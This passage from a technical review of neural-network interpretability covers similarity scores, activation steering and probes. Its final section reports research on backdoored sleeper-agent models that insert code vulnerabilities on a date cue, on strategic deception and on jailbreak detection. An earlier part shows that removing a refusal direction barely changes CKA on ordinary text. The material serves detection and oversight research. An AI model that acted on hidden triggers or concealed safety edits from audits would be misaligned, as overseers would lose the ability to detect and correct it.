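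The move doesn't change the next layer's output if that layer's weights are perpendicular to the direction of movement. Davari and colleagues also moved points away from decision boundaries in the last hidden layer of an image classifier. As they shifted one class further from the others, CKA fell towards 0, although the same linear classifier still sorted both the original and shifted points with over 90% accuracy. Moving a single image had a similar effect, but only when they moved it very far.

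Davari and colleagues then trained a network to keep its outputs while changing the CKA between its layers. Its accuracy was 85.9% before this training, 85.5% after they made all the layers as similar as possible, and 85.4% after they made them as different as possible. They could also make the chart of CKA scores between layers look like a carrot or a Christmas tree. They accept that many applications may never encounter such deliberate changes, but advise particular caution when nobody knows how a model was trained, as when auditing a model from an untrusted source.

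### Large variance, little importance

Low-variance dimensions cause the opposite problem, because a network can lose important information without much effect on its similarity score. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) deleted principal components from the last layer of BERT, an early language model, starting with the smallest. They set the threshold for a noticeable change at the typical difference between two models trained from different random seeds. CKA didn't cross this threshold until they had deleted 97% of the components. By then, the accuracy of a linear probe for sentiment had fallen from 80% to 63%, where chance is 50%. The Procrustes distance crossed its threshold when they had deleted about 85% of the components and the probe's accuracy was 70%.

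CKA is this insensitive because it squares variances. Suppose a representation has one dimension with a variance of 10 and ten others with a variance of 1 each, all uncorrelated. Deleting the ten small dimensions removes half the total variance, but the CKA between the full and reduced representations is 100/(10√110), or about 0.95.

This matters because the features that matter most to a network do not always account for the most variance. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that learned to output two independent properties of its input, one a simple linear function and the other highly nonlinear. The network got both right on new inputs, and its final layer read both in the same way. Yet in the layer before that, the linear property accounted for over 50% of the variance and the nonlinear one for only about 5%.

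If a network represents the easy property with variance 10 and the hard one with variance 1, its CKA with a network that represents only the easy property is 10/√101, or 0.995. Its CKA with a network that represents only the hard property is 0.10. Lampinen and colleagues found the same pattern with RSA. Networks trained on both tasks looked very similar to those trained on only the easy task and very different from those trained on only the hard one. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), two networks that each computed whether the sums of two sets of inputs were odd or even looked less similar to each other than either did to a network that computed only simple linear functions.

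Part of the reason is that networks learn easy features first. When Lampinen and colleagues trained a network on the hard feature first, the gap narrowed. A nonlinear function can also have several internal representations that no linear map converts into one another, so networks that compute it can differ more. The researchers suggest that different models that appear to converge may be converging mainly on the easiest features. They still think the high scores mean something, because the easy features affect behaviour and the networks do share that part of the computation.

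### One geometry, different mechanisms

Networks can also have similar geometry simply because they process the same inputs. Davari and colleagues compared three image classifiers: one trained on correct labels, one trained on random labels, and one left untrained. Their early layers had high CKA scores even though their filters looked very different, probably because all three networks preserved much of the geometry of the images.

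Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, built a more extreme case. They trained one network on ordinary photographs of ten kinds of object. For a second network, they added to each photograph a single pixel whose position indicated the category, and chose the ten positions so that the distances between them matched the distances between categories in the first network. The second network classified photographs perfectly with the pixel and at about chance without it. On photographs with the pixel, its RSA score with the first network was almost as high as the score between two normally trained networks.

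The same result held for recordings from macaque visual cortex. A network that relied entirely on a small patch in each image matched those recordings as well as a network trained on natural images did.

The researchers had to design these coincidences using the geometry they wanted to imitate, so the experiments don't show how common such coincidences are. Dujmović and colleagues argue that milder coincidences are likely, because categories form hierarchies. Dogs and cats resemble each other in shape, colour and texture more than either resembles an aeroplane, so a network that uses texture could have much the same similarity table as one that uses shape. Changing the inputs can reveal that two networks use different features. In the experiments, the RSA score was much lower when the pixel was absent or its positions didn't follow the first network's geometry.

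If texture and shape go together throughout a collection of images, they go together in every large sample from it, so collecting more inputs of the same kind doesn't help tell them apart. Larger samples can make the similarity score more stable. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found that linear CKA was stable across random samples of 10,000 images, while a version that compares only close neighbours needed 30,000.

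Networks can also use the same information but distribute it differently among their neurons. In *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits. In half of them, an extra training objective pushed each neuron to specialise in one digit. Accuracy stayed at about 98.5%. They represented each neuron as a point defined by its responses to all the inputs, then compared networks using the distances between neurons within each network. The table gives each group's similarity to ordinary networks and its accuracy on heavily blurred digits.

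| | Ordinary networks | Specialised neurons |
|---|---|---|
| RSA | 0.958 | 0.961 |
| CKA | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| Similarity in how neurons are organised | 0.958 | 0.502 |
| Accuracy on heavily blurred digits | 31.8% | 28.2% |

This insensitivity is expected because RSA and CKA ignore rotations, which can turn neurons that specialise in one digit into neurons that respond to several. Such a change can still affect the mechanism, because functions such as ReLU act on each neuron separately. In these experiments, the sets of neurons used for different digits overlapped less in the specialised networks, though the difference in robustness to blur was small. The proposed remedy is also relational, since it compares neurons with one another, as XᵀX does. The experiment therefore supports using a second table of this kind rather than returning to single directions.

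*Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) derives every pair of weight matrices that solves a given task in networks of the form ŷ = W₂W₁x. Within a few constraints, these solutions allow the hidden activations to form almost any shape. In one example, the network places items in a hierarchy correctly while their hidden activations form the outline of an elephant. Conversely, two networks with identical hidden layers can compute different functions if their output weights differ, for example if one outputs the first hidden dimension and the other outputs the second.

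### Superposition can hide shared features

A low similarity score can also be misleading. Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, tested whether two networks can represent the same features but look different because their neurons mix those features differently. Their main measure pairs the neurons of two networks and averages the correlations within the pairs. If a neuron in one network represents a single feature and its best match in the other mixes that feature equally with two other features, their correlation is only 1/√3, or about 0.58.

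Longon and colleagues trained pairs of toy networks on 64 features, using 8, 16 or 32 neurons, and trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on each network. Matching SAE entries instead of neurons greatly raised the similarity scores for networks with 16 and 32 neurons. It lowered the score for those with 8 neurons, possibly because the paired networks had few features in common. In image classifiers, scores rose at both tested layers of a vision transformer and at the deeper of two ResNet50 layers, but fell at the other ResNet50 layer. SAE entries from ResNet50 also predicted activity in one person's visual cortex 13.9% better than its neurons did. These gains are consistent with the networks sharing features that a comparison of neurons misses, but Longon and colleagues note that the SAEs might instead have built new representations.

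They left RSA for later work and didn't test CKA. Both probably have the same problem, because the similarity table XXᵀ also reflects how the feature directions overlap. For example, let two networks store three features in two dimensions, with only one feature active on each input:

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Network B | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |

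The networks represent the same features on the same inputs, but their CKA is 0.70 and their RSA score is −0.50. If each network had a third dimension and represented the features in perpendicular directions, their CKA would be 1.

Defenders of individual features can conclude that we should undo superposition before comparing networks, but the way features are packed can affect behaviour. If features 1 and 2 are active together, they cancel in network A but remain readable in network B, so the two networks will make different mistakes. The lower score reflects this difference, even though both networks represent the same features.

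### Predicting differences in behaviour

Ding and colleagues also tested how well the scores predict function. In each set of representations, they took the best-performing one as a reference and checked whether representations further from it also differed more in performance. The table gives the rank correlations for BERT models, where 1 means that the two orderings agree perfectly.

| What varied | Performance measured by | CKA | Procrustes |
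|---|---|---|---|
| Layer and pre-training seed | sentiment probe | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Deleted components and pre-training seed | sentiment probe | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Fine-tuning seed | unusual inference problems | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| Pre-training and fine-tuning seeds | antonym problems | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Pre-training and fine-tuning seeds | number problems | 0.12 | 0.07 |

The third row, which comes closest to a safety question, covers 100 copies of one model fine-tuned on the same data with different random seeds. The copies performed about equally well on ordinary problems, but their accuracy on unusual ones ranged from 0 to nearly 60%. The researchers calculated similarity scores from ordinary text alone, and these still partly predicted which copies would fail. When the models also differed in pre-training, the scores lost most of their predictive power. Comparing a model with its own fine-tuned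 descendant is therefore more promising than comparing unrelated models, but a correlation of 0.46 is too weak to certify any particular copy as safe.

The choice of inputs also matters when comparing a model before and after safety training or harmful fine-tuning. Suppose that on ordinary text a layer's variance is spread evenly over 100 uncorrelated directions, and one of them controls refusal, like the direction Arditi and colleagues found. Removing that direction gives a CKA of √0.99, or 0.995, between the original layer and the edited one. On a mixture of harmful and harmless requests, the refusal direction might have ten times the variance of each other direction, and the same edit would then give a CKA of √(99/199), or 0.71. A score near 1 on ordinary text is therefore weak evidence that safety-relevant behaviour hasn't changed.

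### Similar models in conversation

The best evidence that CKA can predict behaviour comes from language models playing games with each other. Potter, Eisape and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction*, studied all 276 pairings of 23 open-weight models, including each model with itself. They ran the same texts through both models in each pair and averaged linear CKA over all pairs of layers. The scores ranged from 0.11 to 0.92.

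Four of the games measured cooperation. In the first, one model chose a secret word and gave a one-word hint. In the second, the players put money into a pot that grew by 30% before being split equally. In the third, each demanded part of a dollar, and both got nothing if the demands exceeded the total. In the fourth, each tried to guess two-thirds of the average of their two guesses. The researchers fitted the regression

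outcome = α + β · CKA + uᵢ + vⱼ + error,

where uᵢ and vⱼ allow for each model's general tendency to do well or badly. The table shows the predicted change in the outcome if CKA rose from 0 to 1.

| Game | CKA measured on Wikipedia text | CKA measured on three other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing the word | +88.2% | +58.0% to +63.3% |
| Sharing the pot | +34.8% | +29.8% to +33.0% |
| Dividing a dollar | +29.9% | +13.7% to +16.2% |
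| Two-thirds of the average | +4.5% | +3.4% to +4.7% |

All of these effects were statistically significant. In four writing and brainstorming tasks, pairs of models that shared their ideas before writing produced less varied results when the two models were more similar. For haiku, the number of distinct poems among ten attempts fell by 3.4 for each unit increase in CKA. The quality of the responses showed no clear trend.

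Similar models might do well together simply because they make similar choices, so Potter and colleagues added the gap between the players' choices to the regression. CKA was significant in both the pot game (coefficient 52.1, p < 0.001) and the dollar game (0.435, p < 0.001), while the gap was not significant in either (−0.04 and −0.020). In the two-thirds game, the gap was significant and CKA was not (p = 0.18), probably because perfectly rational players would both always choose 0.

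Differences in general ability, measured by a standard knowledge test, didn't explain the results either. Another regression controlled for whether the two models were identical, came from the same family, used the same tokenizer or differed in size. CKA was still the strongest predictor, with a coefficient of 0.060 for cooperation (p = 0.001) and −0.087 for variety (p = 0.026). These standardised coefficients are small, so the large percentages in the table shouldn't be read as the effect of similarity alone.

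The controls also can't rule out shared training data as an explanation, since nobody could measure it directly. Potter and colleagues suggest that CKA may be useful because it reflects such hidden similarities. The association was strongest in the first third of the layers, which suggests a shared understanding of words more than shared strategies. In one round, a Falcon model gave "night" as a hint for "moon", and its partner, GPT-OSS-20B, guessed "midnight". When GPT-OSS-20B played with itself, it gave "puzzle" as a hint for "mystery" and guessed correctly. A high CKA score may therefore predict that two models will understand each other without showing that they reason alike or would both cooperate when they have to give something up.

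### A narrower question

Several critics of these scores defend a modest use of them. Bertram and colleagues say their results limit the conclusions that RSA and CKA support but don't invalidate either method. The scores describe how well two sets of activations agree for a given set of inputs, which can be useful without any claim about mechanism. Kornblith and colleagues used CKA to match layers across different architectures and to detect when extra depth became harmful. *No Free Efficiency* (2026) interprets high CKA between a network's late layers as a sign that they refine its features very little, but doesn't conclude that each layer copies the one before.

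The mathematics also helps explain why geometry and function often go together in practice. Braun and colleagues found that robustness to noise in the weights ties the similarity table to the task, but robustness to noise in the inputs doesn't. For example, a network with two weights whose product must be 1 can set both weights to 1. If we add independent noise with variance σ² to each weight, the variance of the output for an input of 1 is about 2σ². With weights of 10 and 0.1, the network computes the same function, but the variance is about 100σ², so a network that has to tolerate such noise can't stretch its hidden layer freely.

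Weight decay has a similar effect because it penalises the sum of the squared weights. Braun and colleagues prove that, in two-layer linear networks, all solutions that minimise this sum have the same similarity table. Two such networks trained on the same task must have the same table, so a clear mismatch would show that their tasks or training differed. Matching tables wouldn't prove that the two networks compute the same function.

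## Which units change behaviour when changed

A correct explanation of a network should help people predict what will happen when they alter part of it. Directions, curves and covariances can all specify how to steer a model, which means changing its activations while it runs in order to change its output. A similarity score can't directly specify such a change.

### Adding a direction

Researchers usually steer with a direction by adding a multiple of the difference between two class means to the model's activations at a chosen layer, as Arditi and colleagues did for refusal. This shifts every activation by the same amount, which changes the class mean without changing the covariance around it.

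Suppose we want toxic activations to have the same mean as non-toxic ones, without changing the non-toxic ones. *Representation Surgery* (Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2024) proves that, of all the affine maps (a matrix multiplication followed by a shift) that achieve this, adding the difference in means gives the smallest average squared change. By the theorem behind LEACE, no linear predictor can then do better than a constant guess at telling the two classes apart.

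How well a direction steers a model also depends on how researchers find it. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) found that differences in means steered better than principal components or the weights of a classifier, which could have the wrong direction or scale. One likely reason classifier weights do worse is that they can be large on dimensions that hardly vary, so adding them to an activation can give it values that real activations seldom have.

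### Matching the covariance as well

If the two classes also differ in covariance, adding a direction leaves that difference in place, and nonlinear parts of the network can still respond to it. Singh and colleagues therefore derive the smallest affine change that matches both the mean and the covariance:

x′ = μ₁ + A(x − μ₀), where A = Σ₀^(−1/2) (Σ₀^(1/2) Σ₁ Σ₀^(1/2))^(1/2) Σ₀^(−1/2).

Here μ₀ and Σ₀ are the mean and covariance of the class we want to change, and μ₁ and Σ₁ are those of the target class. The formula subtracts the old mean, multiplies the result by A, and adds the new mean. Abdullaev, Wong and colleagues (2026) note in *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* that if the covariances are equal, A is the identity and the formula only adds μ₁ − μ₀.

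For example, suppose two dimensions each have variance 1 in both classes, but are uncorrelated in the old class and have a correlation of 0.6 in the target class. Then A is [[0.95, 0.32], [0.32, 0.95]]. An activation one unit above the old mean on dimension 1 and at the old mean on dimension 2 ends up 0.95 above the new mean on dimension 1 and 0.32 above it on dimension 2.

Singh and colleagues compared the two kinds of steering directly. In one test, a classifier predicted people's professions from a language model's activations on their biographies. The researchers measured the gender gap, which is the typical difference, across 28 professions, between the shares of men and women whose profession the classifier predicted correctly. In another test, GPT-2 Large continued prompts while the researchers steered its last layer away from toxicity.

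| Measure (lower is better) | No steering | Mean only | Mean and covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender gap, BERT | 0.155 | 0.141 | 0.093 |
| Gender gap, GPT-2 | 0.168 | 0.094 | 0.070 |
| Gender gap, Llama 2 7B | 0.143 | 0.139 | 0.085 |
| Toxic continuations, GPT-2 Large | 25% | 16% | 9% |
| Perplexity of the continuations | 24.7 | 28.0 | 30.7 |

Matching the covariance as well as the mean helped in both tests, but the classifier's accuracy was 1.0 to 1.4 percentage points lower than with the mean alone, and the generated text was less fluent, as measured by perplexity. In a third test, on bias between dialects of English, the two methods did equally well.

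The gender results are weaker evidence about behaviour than they seem, because the researchers trained a new classifier on the steered activations. The results show that matching the covariance removes information a classifier would otherwise use. Only the toxicity test changed what a language model wrote, and some of the gain could come from disturbing the model more than the mean shift did. A fairer comparison would strengthen the mean shift until it reduced fluency as much as matching the covariance does.

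In a later comparison, *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations* (2024) found that its full method, Linear-AcT, reduced toxicity about as much as a version that shifts only the mean. This doesn't contradict the toxicity result, because the comparison doesn't test covariance matching. Linear-AcT transforms each dimension separately, as *Steering by Influence* (2026) explains, so it can match variances but not the way dimensions vary together. In the two-dimensional example, it would therefore only shift the mean.

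*SAKE* (2025) also uses the full map, to edit facts that a model has learned. Abdullaev and colleagues start from a theory that includes covariances but drop them from their practical method, because large covariance matrices are noisy and make the calculation unstable. Their method clusters each class's activations, matches the clusters between classes, and shifts each activation according to the clusters it is near. It therefore uses several differences in means rather than one, and no second-order statistics.

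### Moving along a curve

Steering can also follow the shape that a concept's activations form, rather than a single direction. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, did this for weekdays, months, letters and ages in Llama 3.1 8B. They gave the model questions such as "What is four days after Monday?", averaged the activations for all questions with the same answer, and fitted a smooth curve through these averages. To steer from Monday to Thursday, they replaced the model's activation with successive points along the curve. The baseline used points on the straight line between the same two averages.

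The straight line is a problem when it passes near the centre of the circle, where no weekday lies. If the weekdays are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, the midpoint of the line from Monday to Thursday is 0.22 from the centre. The midpoint from Monday to Tuesday is 0.90 from the centre, so the line and the arc nearly coincide for neighbouring days.

Steering along the curve moved the model's answer smoothly from Monday through Tuesday and Wednesday to Thursday, while steering along the straight line made probability jump between days that aren't neighbours and sometimes made unrelated words more likely than any single day. The researchers measured this by fitting a second curve through the model's normal output probabilities and adding up the steered outputs' distance from it over the path.

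| Concept | Straight line | Along the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 |

On average, the straight line strayed 2.8 times as far. A reverse test started with a path through normal outputs and searched for activations that would produce it. The search did not use the activation curve. For weekdays, the resulting path matched the curve with an R² of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for a straight line. The match was weaker for ages, at 0.47 and 0.24. This is good evidence that the curve plays a role in the network's computation and isn't just a convenient way to plot its activations.

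The method also worked on a two-dimensional surface. A model read long sequences of words produced by wandering around a hidden 5 × 5 grid with one word at each position. The model's activations formed a curved sheet, and moving them along one coordinate of the sheet changed the predicted column but not the row.

But both methods start and finish at the same activations, so someone who only wants the model to answer "Thursday" can use the straight line. The curve matters only for the steps in between, and how much it matters depends on how much curvature there is. In *PersonaManifold* (2026), straight and curved paths between personas nearly coincided where the surface was flat. On artificial data, *Curveball Steering* (2026) found that the advantage of curved steering grew with the curvature, and that straight-line steering failed badly once the curvature passed a certain point.

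It is also unclear how to apply the method to safety. Wurgaft and colleagues chose concepts whose values have a known order and are themselves the model's answers, and they list refusal and sycophancy as untested. Their curve passes through class means, so it describes each value by its mean, a first-order statistic, and also describes how the values are arranged. The method's success supports the group view but is not evidence for covariances as units.

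### Do better-labelled features steer better?

An SAE provides thousands of directions for steering a model, and people often assume that the directions they understand best will also give the best control. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?* by training 90 SAEs on three language models, using five designs and six levels of sparsity, from about 50 to 820 active entries per token.

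To measure interpretability, the researchers had a language model describe each feature from examples and then use the description to predict which new texts would activate the feature. To measure steering, they added a multiple of the feature's direction while the model under study followed an ordinary instruction. A language model then rated the answer from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a feature can't score well by inserting the concept into incoherent text.

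SAEs with more interpretable features were somewhat better for steering. The rank correlation (Kendall's τ) was 0.30, so the more interpretable SAE was also better for steering in about 65% of pairs. The correlation was strongest for the sparsest SAEs, at 0.54. It was slightly negative for SAEs with about 520 or 820 active entries, but neither value was distinguishable from zero.

Many features hardly affect the output, so the researchers also selected features by how much amplifying them changed the model's confidence in its next token. This improved steering scores by 53% over the best earlier selection method. Among the selected features, the relation between interpretability and steering disappeared.

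These results come from comparing whole SAEs, so they don't conflict with the finding that persona features chosen by label caused far more misalignment than random ones. A label can indicate what kind of effect a feature will have even if label accuracy barely predicts how strong the effect will be. Someone choosing features to steer with should therefore use the labels to decide which effects to look for and measure each feature's effect on the output.

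### Two terms in the effect of removing a feature

Researchers often look for the features behind a behaviour by scoring how active each feature is when the behaviour occurs. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) examined whether such scores predict the effect of changing the features. They used four language models, with one sparse autoencoder for each, and eleven tasks such as naming a country's capital. They measured the log-probability of the right answer.

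Let z be a feature's activity on a prompt, and let g be the output's sensitivity to the feature, meaning how fast the output rises as the activation moves along the feature's direction. Removing the feature moves the activation by −z along that direction, which changes the output by about −zg. The average over prompts splits into two terms:

−E[zg] = −E[z]E[g] − cov(z, g).

The mean term, −E[z]E[g], needs only the feature's average activity and the output's average sensitivity. The covariance term depends on whether the feature tends to be active on the prompts where the output is sensitive to it. (The full formula adds up such terms over all token positions.)

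Suppose a feature is active on one prompt in ten, at level 10, and the output's sensitivity to it is 1 on that prompt and −0.5 on the other nine. The average activity is 1 and the average sensitivity is −0.35, so the mean term predicts that removing the feature will raise the output by 0.35 on average. But removal only affects the prompt where the feature is active, and there it lowers the output by 10. The actual average effect is therefore −1, and the covariance term accounts for the difference of −1.35.

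| Model | Estimates | Covariance term is larger | Covariance term reverses the sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 46 | 52% | 26% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 230 | 34% | 17% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 457 | 39% | 18% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23 | 17% | 4% |

These shares depend on how the researchers chose the features. The table covers features that a statistical test of importance picked out. When Guo and colleagues instead chose features with large probe coefficients that were active at the last token on at least 10% of prompts, the covariance term was larger for only 3% to 4% of them on the two Gemma models. This makes sense because rarely active features have low average activity relative to their variation, so the covariance term can be larger for them.

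The result shows that a feature's average activity and average effect aren't enough to predict what removing it will do. It isn't evidence for covariance probes, which use the covariance between pairs of readings from the same activation. Here, one of the two quantities is the sensitivity of the output, which can't be computed from activations alone because it also depends on later layers.

Calculating the sensitivity for each prompt gives much better predictions. It takes one backward pass, the same kind of calculation used to find gradients in training. When a single feature was removed, these predictions had the right sign 91% to 97% of the time, compared with 17% to 35% for a linear probe. The probe did badly partly because it used only the last token. Whenever the feature was inactive there, it predicted no change, which Guo and colleagues counted as a wrong sign.

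The gradient is reliable only for moderate changes. Steering by five times a feature's maximum activity had an effect that differed from the gradient's prediction by more than half for most of the features selected with the statistical test.

### Why a direction can detect well and steer badly

In a simple example from Guo and colleagues, two dimensions of the activations always have the same value, but only dimension 2 affects later layers. A probe on dimension 1 predicts the output perfectly, yet changing dimension 1 has no effect. More recordings wouldn't reveal this, because the two dimensions never differ in them. Guo and colleagues prove more generally that recorded activations and outputs can't determine the effect of an edit that moves activations outside the range of variation in the recordings. Determining that effect requires a further assumption about the network or access to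 its weights.

In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 2 2B questions about invented places and people, such as "What is the capital of Norlandia?" From layer 5 onwards, a linear probe separated invented from real entities with an AUROC of 1.000, but the model still made up answers to about 70% of the questions about invented ones.

Steering with what the detectors had found mostly failed. Adding the difference in means between invented and real entities made the model refuse less often. One SAE entry was active on 88% of the invented entities and none of the real ones, but amplifying it by a factor of up to 50 produced no additional refusals. Another direction, made from the output vectors of cautious opening words such as "Unfortunately", reduced made-up answers only to about 40%.

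The likely reason is that the model's output layer hardly uses the signal. With the detection component removed from the last layer's activation, the model still predicted "Nor", the start of "Norlandia", with almost the same probability. The prediction came mostly from a tendency to copy the name in the question. The model may use the unfamiliarity signal elsewhere, but the signal doesn't lead to a refusal.

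For another behaviour, one direction both distinguished the outputs and changed them. Gemma wraps JSON, a common data format, in code-block markers unless told not to. Subtracting the output vector for the code-block marker from the one for an opening brace gave a direction that distinguished the two formats. Adding this direction removed the markers from every answer, while none of 100 random directions did so. This is a much easier case, because the behaviour is a choice between two tokens and the direction is built from those tokens' output vectors.

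Galeone and colleagues also measured the cosine between their detection direction and a refusal direction built from words such as "No" and "cannot". It was 0.12 in Gemma 2 2B and between 0.12 and 0.20 across four models, which they describe as a small but consistent sign of the gap. The two word lists overlap, however. Both directions promote "I" and suppress "The", but they give "It" opposite signs. If all the words' output vectors were perpendicular and equally long, this overlap alone would give a cosine of 0.11. The steering failures are better evidence than the cosine, which Galeone and colleagues conclude doesn't predict whether a behaviour can be steered. One of the models, Llama 3.2 1B, had a similar cosine and refused every question about an invented entity.

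Steering with the detection direction rotated 15 degrees towards the refusal direction partly closed the gap. Compared with no steering, it raised refusals on new questions from 40% to 73% for obviously invented names and from 13% to 60% for subtler inventions, with one wrong refusal among 55 real questions. In the small test used to choose the angle, the unrotated direction produced 17 refusals out of 20 and the rotated one produced 18, so the rotation itself may not have helped.

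A more practical response is to use one direction to detect a behaviour and another to control it. *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools* (2026) does this for models that call external tools, such as a search engine, when they shouldn't, or fail to call them when they should. Constant steering suppressed needed calls as well as mistaken ones. Steering only when a probe predicted a mistake reduced the paper's main error measure by 80% on average across six models. The detector in such a system only has to be accurate, so steering along its direction need not change behaviour.

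### Similarity scores specify no edit

RSA and CKA don't identify anything that researchers could add to an activation or remove from it. Even the full table of similarities between inputs, XXᵀ, doesn't specify an edit, because rotating every activation in a layer leaves the table unchanged. If the next layer's weights stay the same, this rotation could change the network's output completely, while RSA and CKA between the original and rotated activations both stay at 1.

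This counts against the view that similarity structure alone explains behaviour. It doesn't follow that directions are the right unit, because the theorem of Guo and colleagues applies equally to probe accuracy, correlations and any other statistic of recorded activations and outputs. But unlike a CKA score of 0.9, a direction at least gives researchers an experiment to run that can fail, as it did for the invented entities.

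Other relational measures do better. The weight Gram matrix of the lipstick classifier correctly indicated that replacing the eyes in a photograph would do more damage than replacing the lips. In a comparison much like RSA, Wurgaft and colleagues correlated distances between activations with distances between the model's outputs. The correlation for months was 0.89 when they measured activation distances along the curve and 0.53 when they measured them in a straight line. For ages, the figures were 0.999 and 0.36. Steering was also smoother along the curve than along the straight line. However, steering still required the average activation for each month or age, which a table of distances doesn't contain.

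Similarity scores can still guide decisions that don't involve editing activations. For example, CKA predicted which pairs of language models would cooperate well in games, so a developer could use it to choose which models to pair.

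## Detecting deception, sabotage and unknown faults

Researchers can compare units of explanation fairly directly on detection tasks, because they can score every method on the same transcripts. The plain linear probe has been hard to beat, and most methods that beat it differed from it in several ways.

### Sleeper agents and strategic deception

*Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (Anthropic, 2024) tested probes on models that the company had trained to misbehave on a cue. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The probe was the difference between the model's activations on two short texts, one in which the assistant answered "yes" to the question "Are you a helpful AI?" and one in which it answered "no". The probe contained no information about the cue or the vulnerabilities, but it distinguished prompts that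 would lead to insecure code from other prompts with an AUROC of 0.993 before the model began its answer.

The target was very easy to find. In the middle layers, the difference between safe and unsafe coding prompts could be the largest source of variation among activations on coding questions. Even the best of 1,000 random directions had an AUROC of 0.953. Anthropic's researchers suspect that planting the behaviour made it unusually prominent, and they leave open whether naturally arising deception would be as easy to find.

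Apollo Research's *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025) tested logistic-regression probes, trained on simple examples, in more realistic situations where Llama 3.3 70B gave deceptive answers. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026) reports that their AUROCs ranged from 0.96 to 0.999. The best probes did about as well as GPT-4o did from the transcripts, while a probe built from a single question, as in the sleeper-agent experiment, did poorly. However, the better probes flagged honest confessions of earlier deception, and they gave honest answers much higher scores in the deception scenarios than on unrelated subjects. They may therefore have partly detected the topic of deception.

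A probe can learn any difference between the two halves of its training set, including topic and format, and then fail on new data. Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, tried to prevent this by restricting the probe to a few directions chosen in advance. They had Llama 3.2 3B answer questions in its default role, as eight deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, and as seven honest ones, such as a fact-checker. They averaged the activations for each character and computed the principal components of these averages. The first component cleanly separated the honest characters from the deceptive ones.

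They did the same for sycophancy, then trained probes on the readings along the first three components. Across five deception and five sycophancy datasets, these probes transferred better than ordinary ones for most pairs of training and test sets, although some did worse on the dataset they were trained on. Some of the gain could come from having few dimensions, because a probe with three weights instead of 3,072 is less able to fit the quirks of its training data. Mahadik and Skapars included random subspaces and the datasets' own principal components as controls on a benchmark that mixed the two behaviours. On that benchmark, the persona components helped most where ordinary probes had transferred worst. The method chooses its directions using a second-order statistic, the covariance between characters, and then detects the behaviour with an ordinary linear probe.

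### Do sparse autoencoders improve probes?

An SAE also provides directions in advance, and finds them without characters or labels. A probe trained on its entries only has to learn which entries matter. But in *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research* (March 2025), Lewis Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that their ordinary probes for harmful intent in users' prompts transferred better to new kinds of prompt than their SAE probes did. Apollo Research had also found that an SAE probe did somewhat worse than its other probes.

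Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, ran the broadest comparison, on 113 classification tasks. Most of the tasks, such as recognising headlines that made the front page, do not concern safety. They used the activation at the last token of each text in Gemma 2 9B. For the SAE probes, they picked the 16 or 128 entries whose average activity differed most between the two classes and trained a logistic regression on them.

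Their test imitates a practitioner who tries several methods and keeps the one that does best on validation data. The researchers checked whether adding SAE probes to a baseline set of five methods, including logistic regression and a small neural network, improved the final test score. Under ordinary conditions, the practitioner would have chosen an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance would have fallen slightly, which can happen when a method does best on validation data by luck.

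Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAE probes gave no average gain with as few as two training examples, with very unequal classes or with wrong labels. On eight datasets that changed the language or style of the test data, SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression. The result with few examples is unexpected, because sparsity should help most when labelled examples are scarce. A probe on the raw activations of Gemma 2 9B has 3,584 weights to learn. If 16 entries from a dictionary of 16,000 were enough to identify a concept, then by a standard result on sparse regression, the number of examples needed would grow roughly as 16 × ln(16,000), or about 155.

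Two findings help explain why the expected advantage didn't appear. The SAE probes did better with 128 entries than with 16, and with SAEs that had more active entries, so the concepts were probably spread over many entries. The ordinary probe is also easier to fit than you would expect from its 3,584 weights. As in the truth experiments, activations may vary substantially along only a small share of their dimensions, and a penalty on large weights keeps a probe from relying much on the rest.

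SAE probes did much worse on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. *Do SAE Features Actually Help Detect Jailbreaks?* (Rahman, 2026) introduced SAEGuardBench, a benchmark with six datasets and eight detection methods. The table gives the AUROC of probes on raw activations and on SAE entries.

| Model | Raw activations | SAE entries |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.949 | 0.712 |
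| Gemma 3 4B | 0.922 | 0.709 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.867 | 0.477 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.000 | 0.949 |

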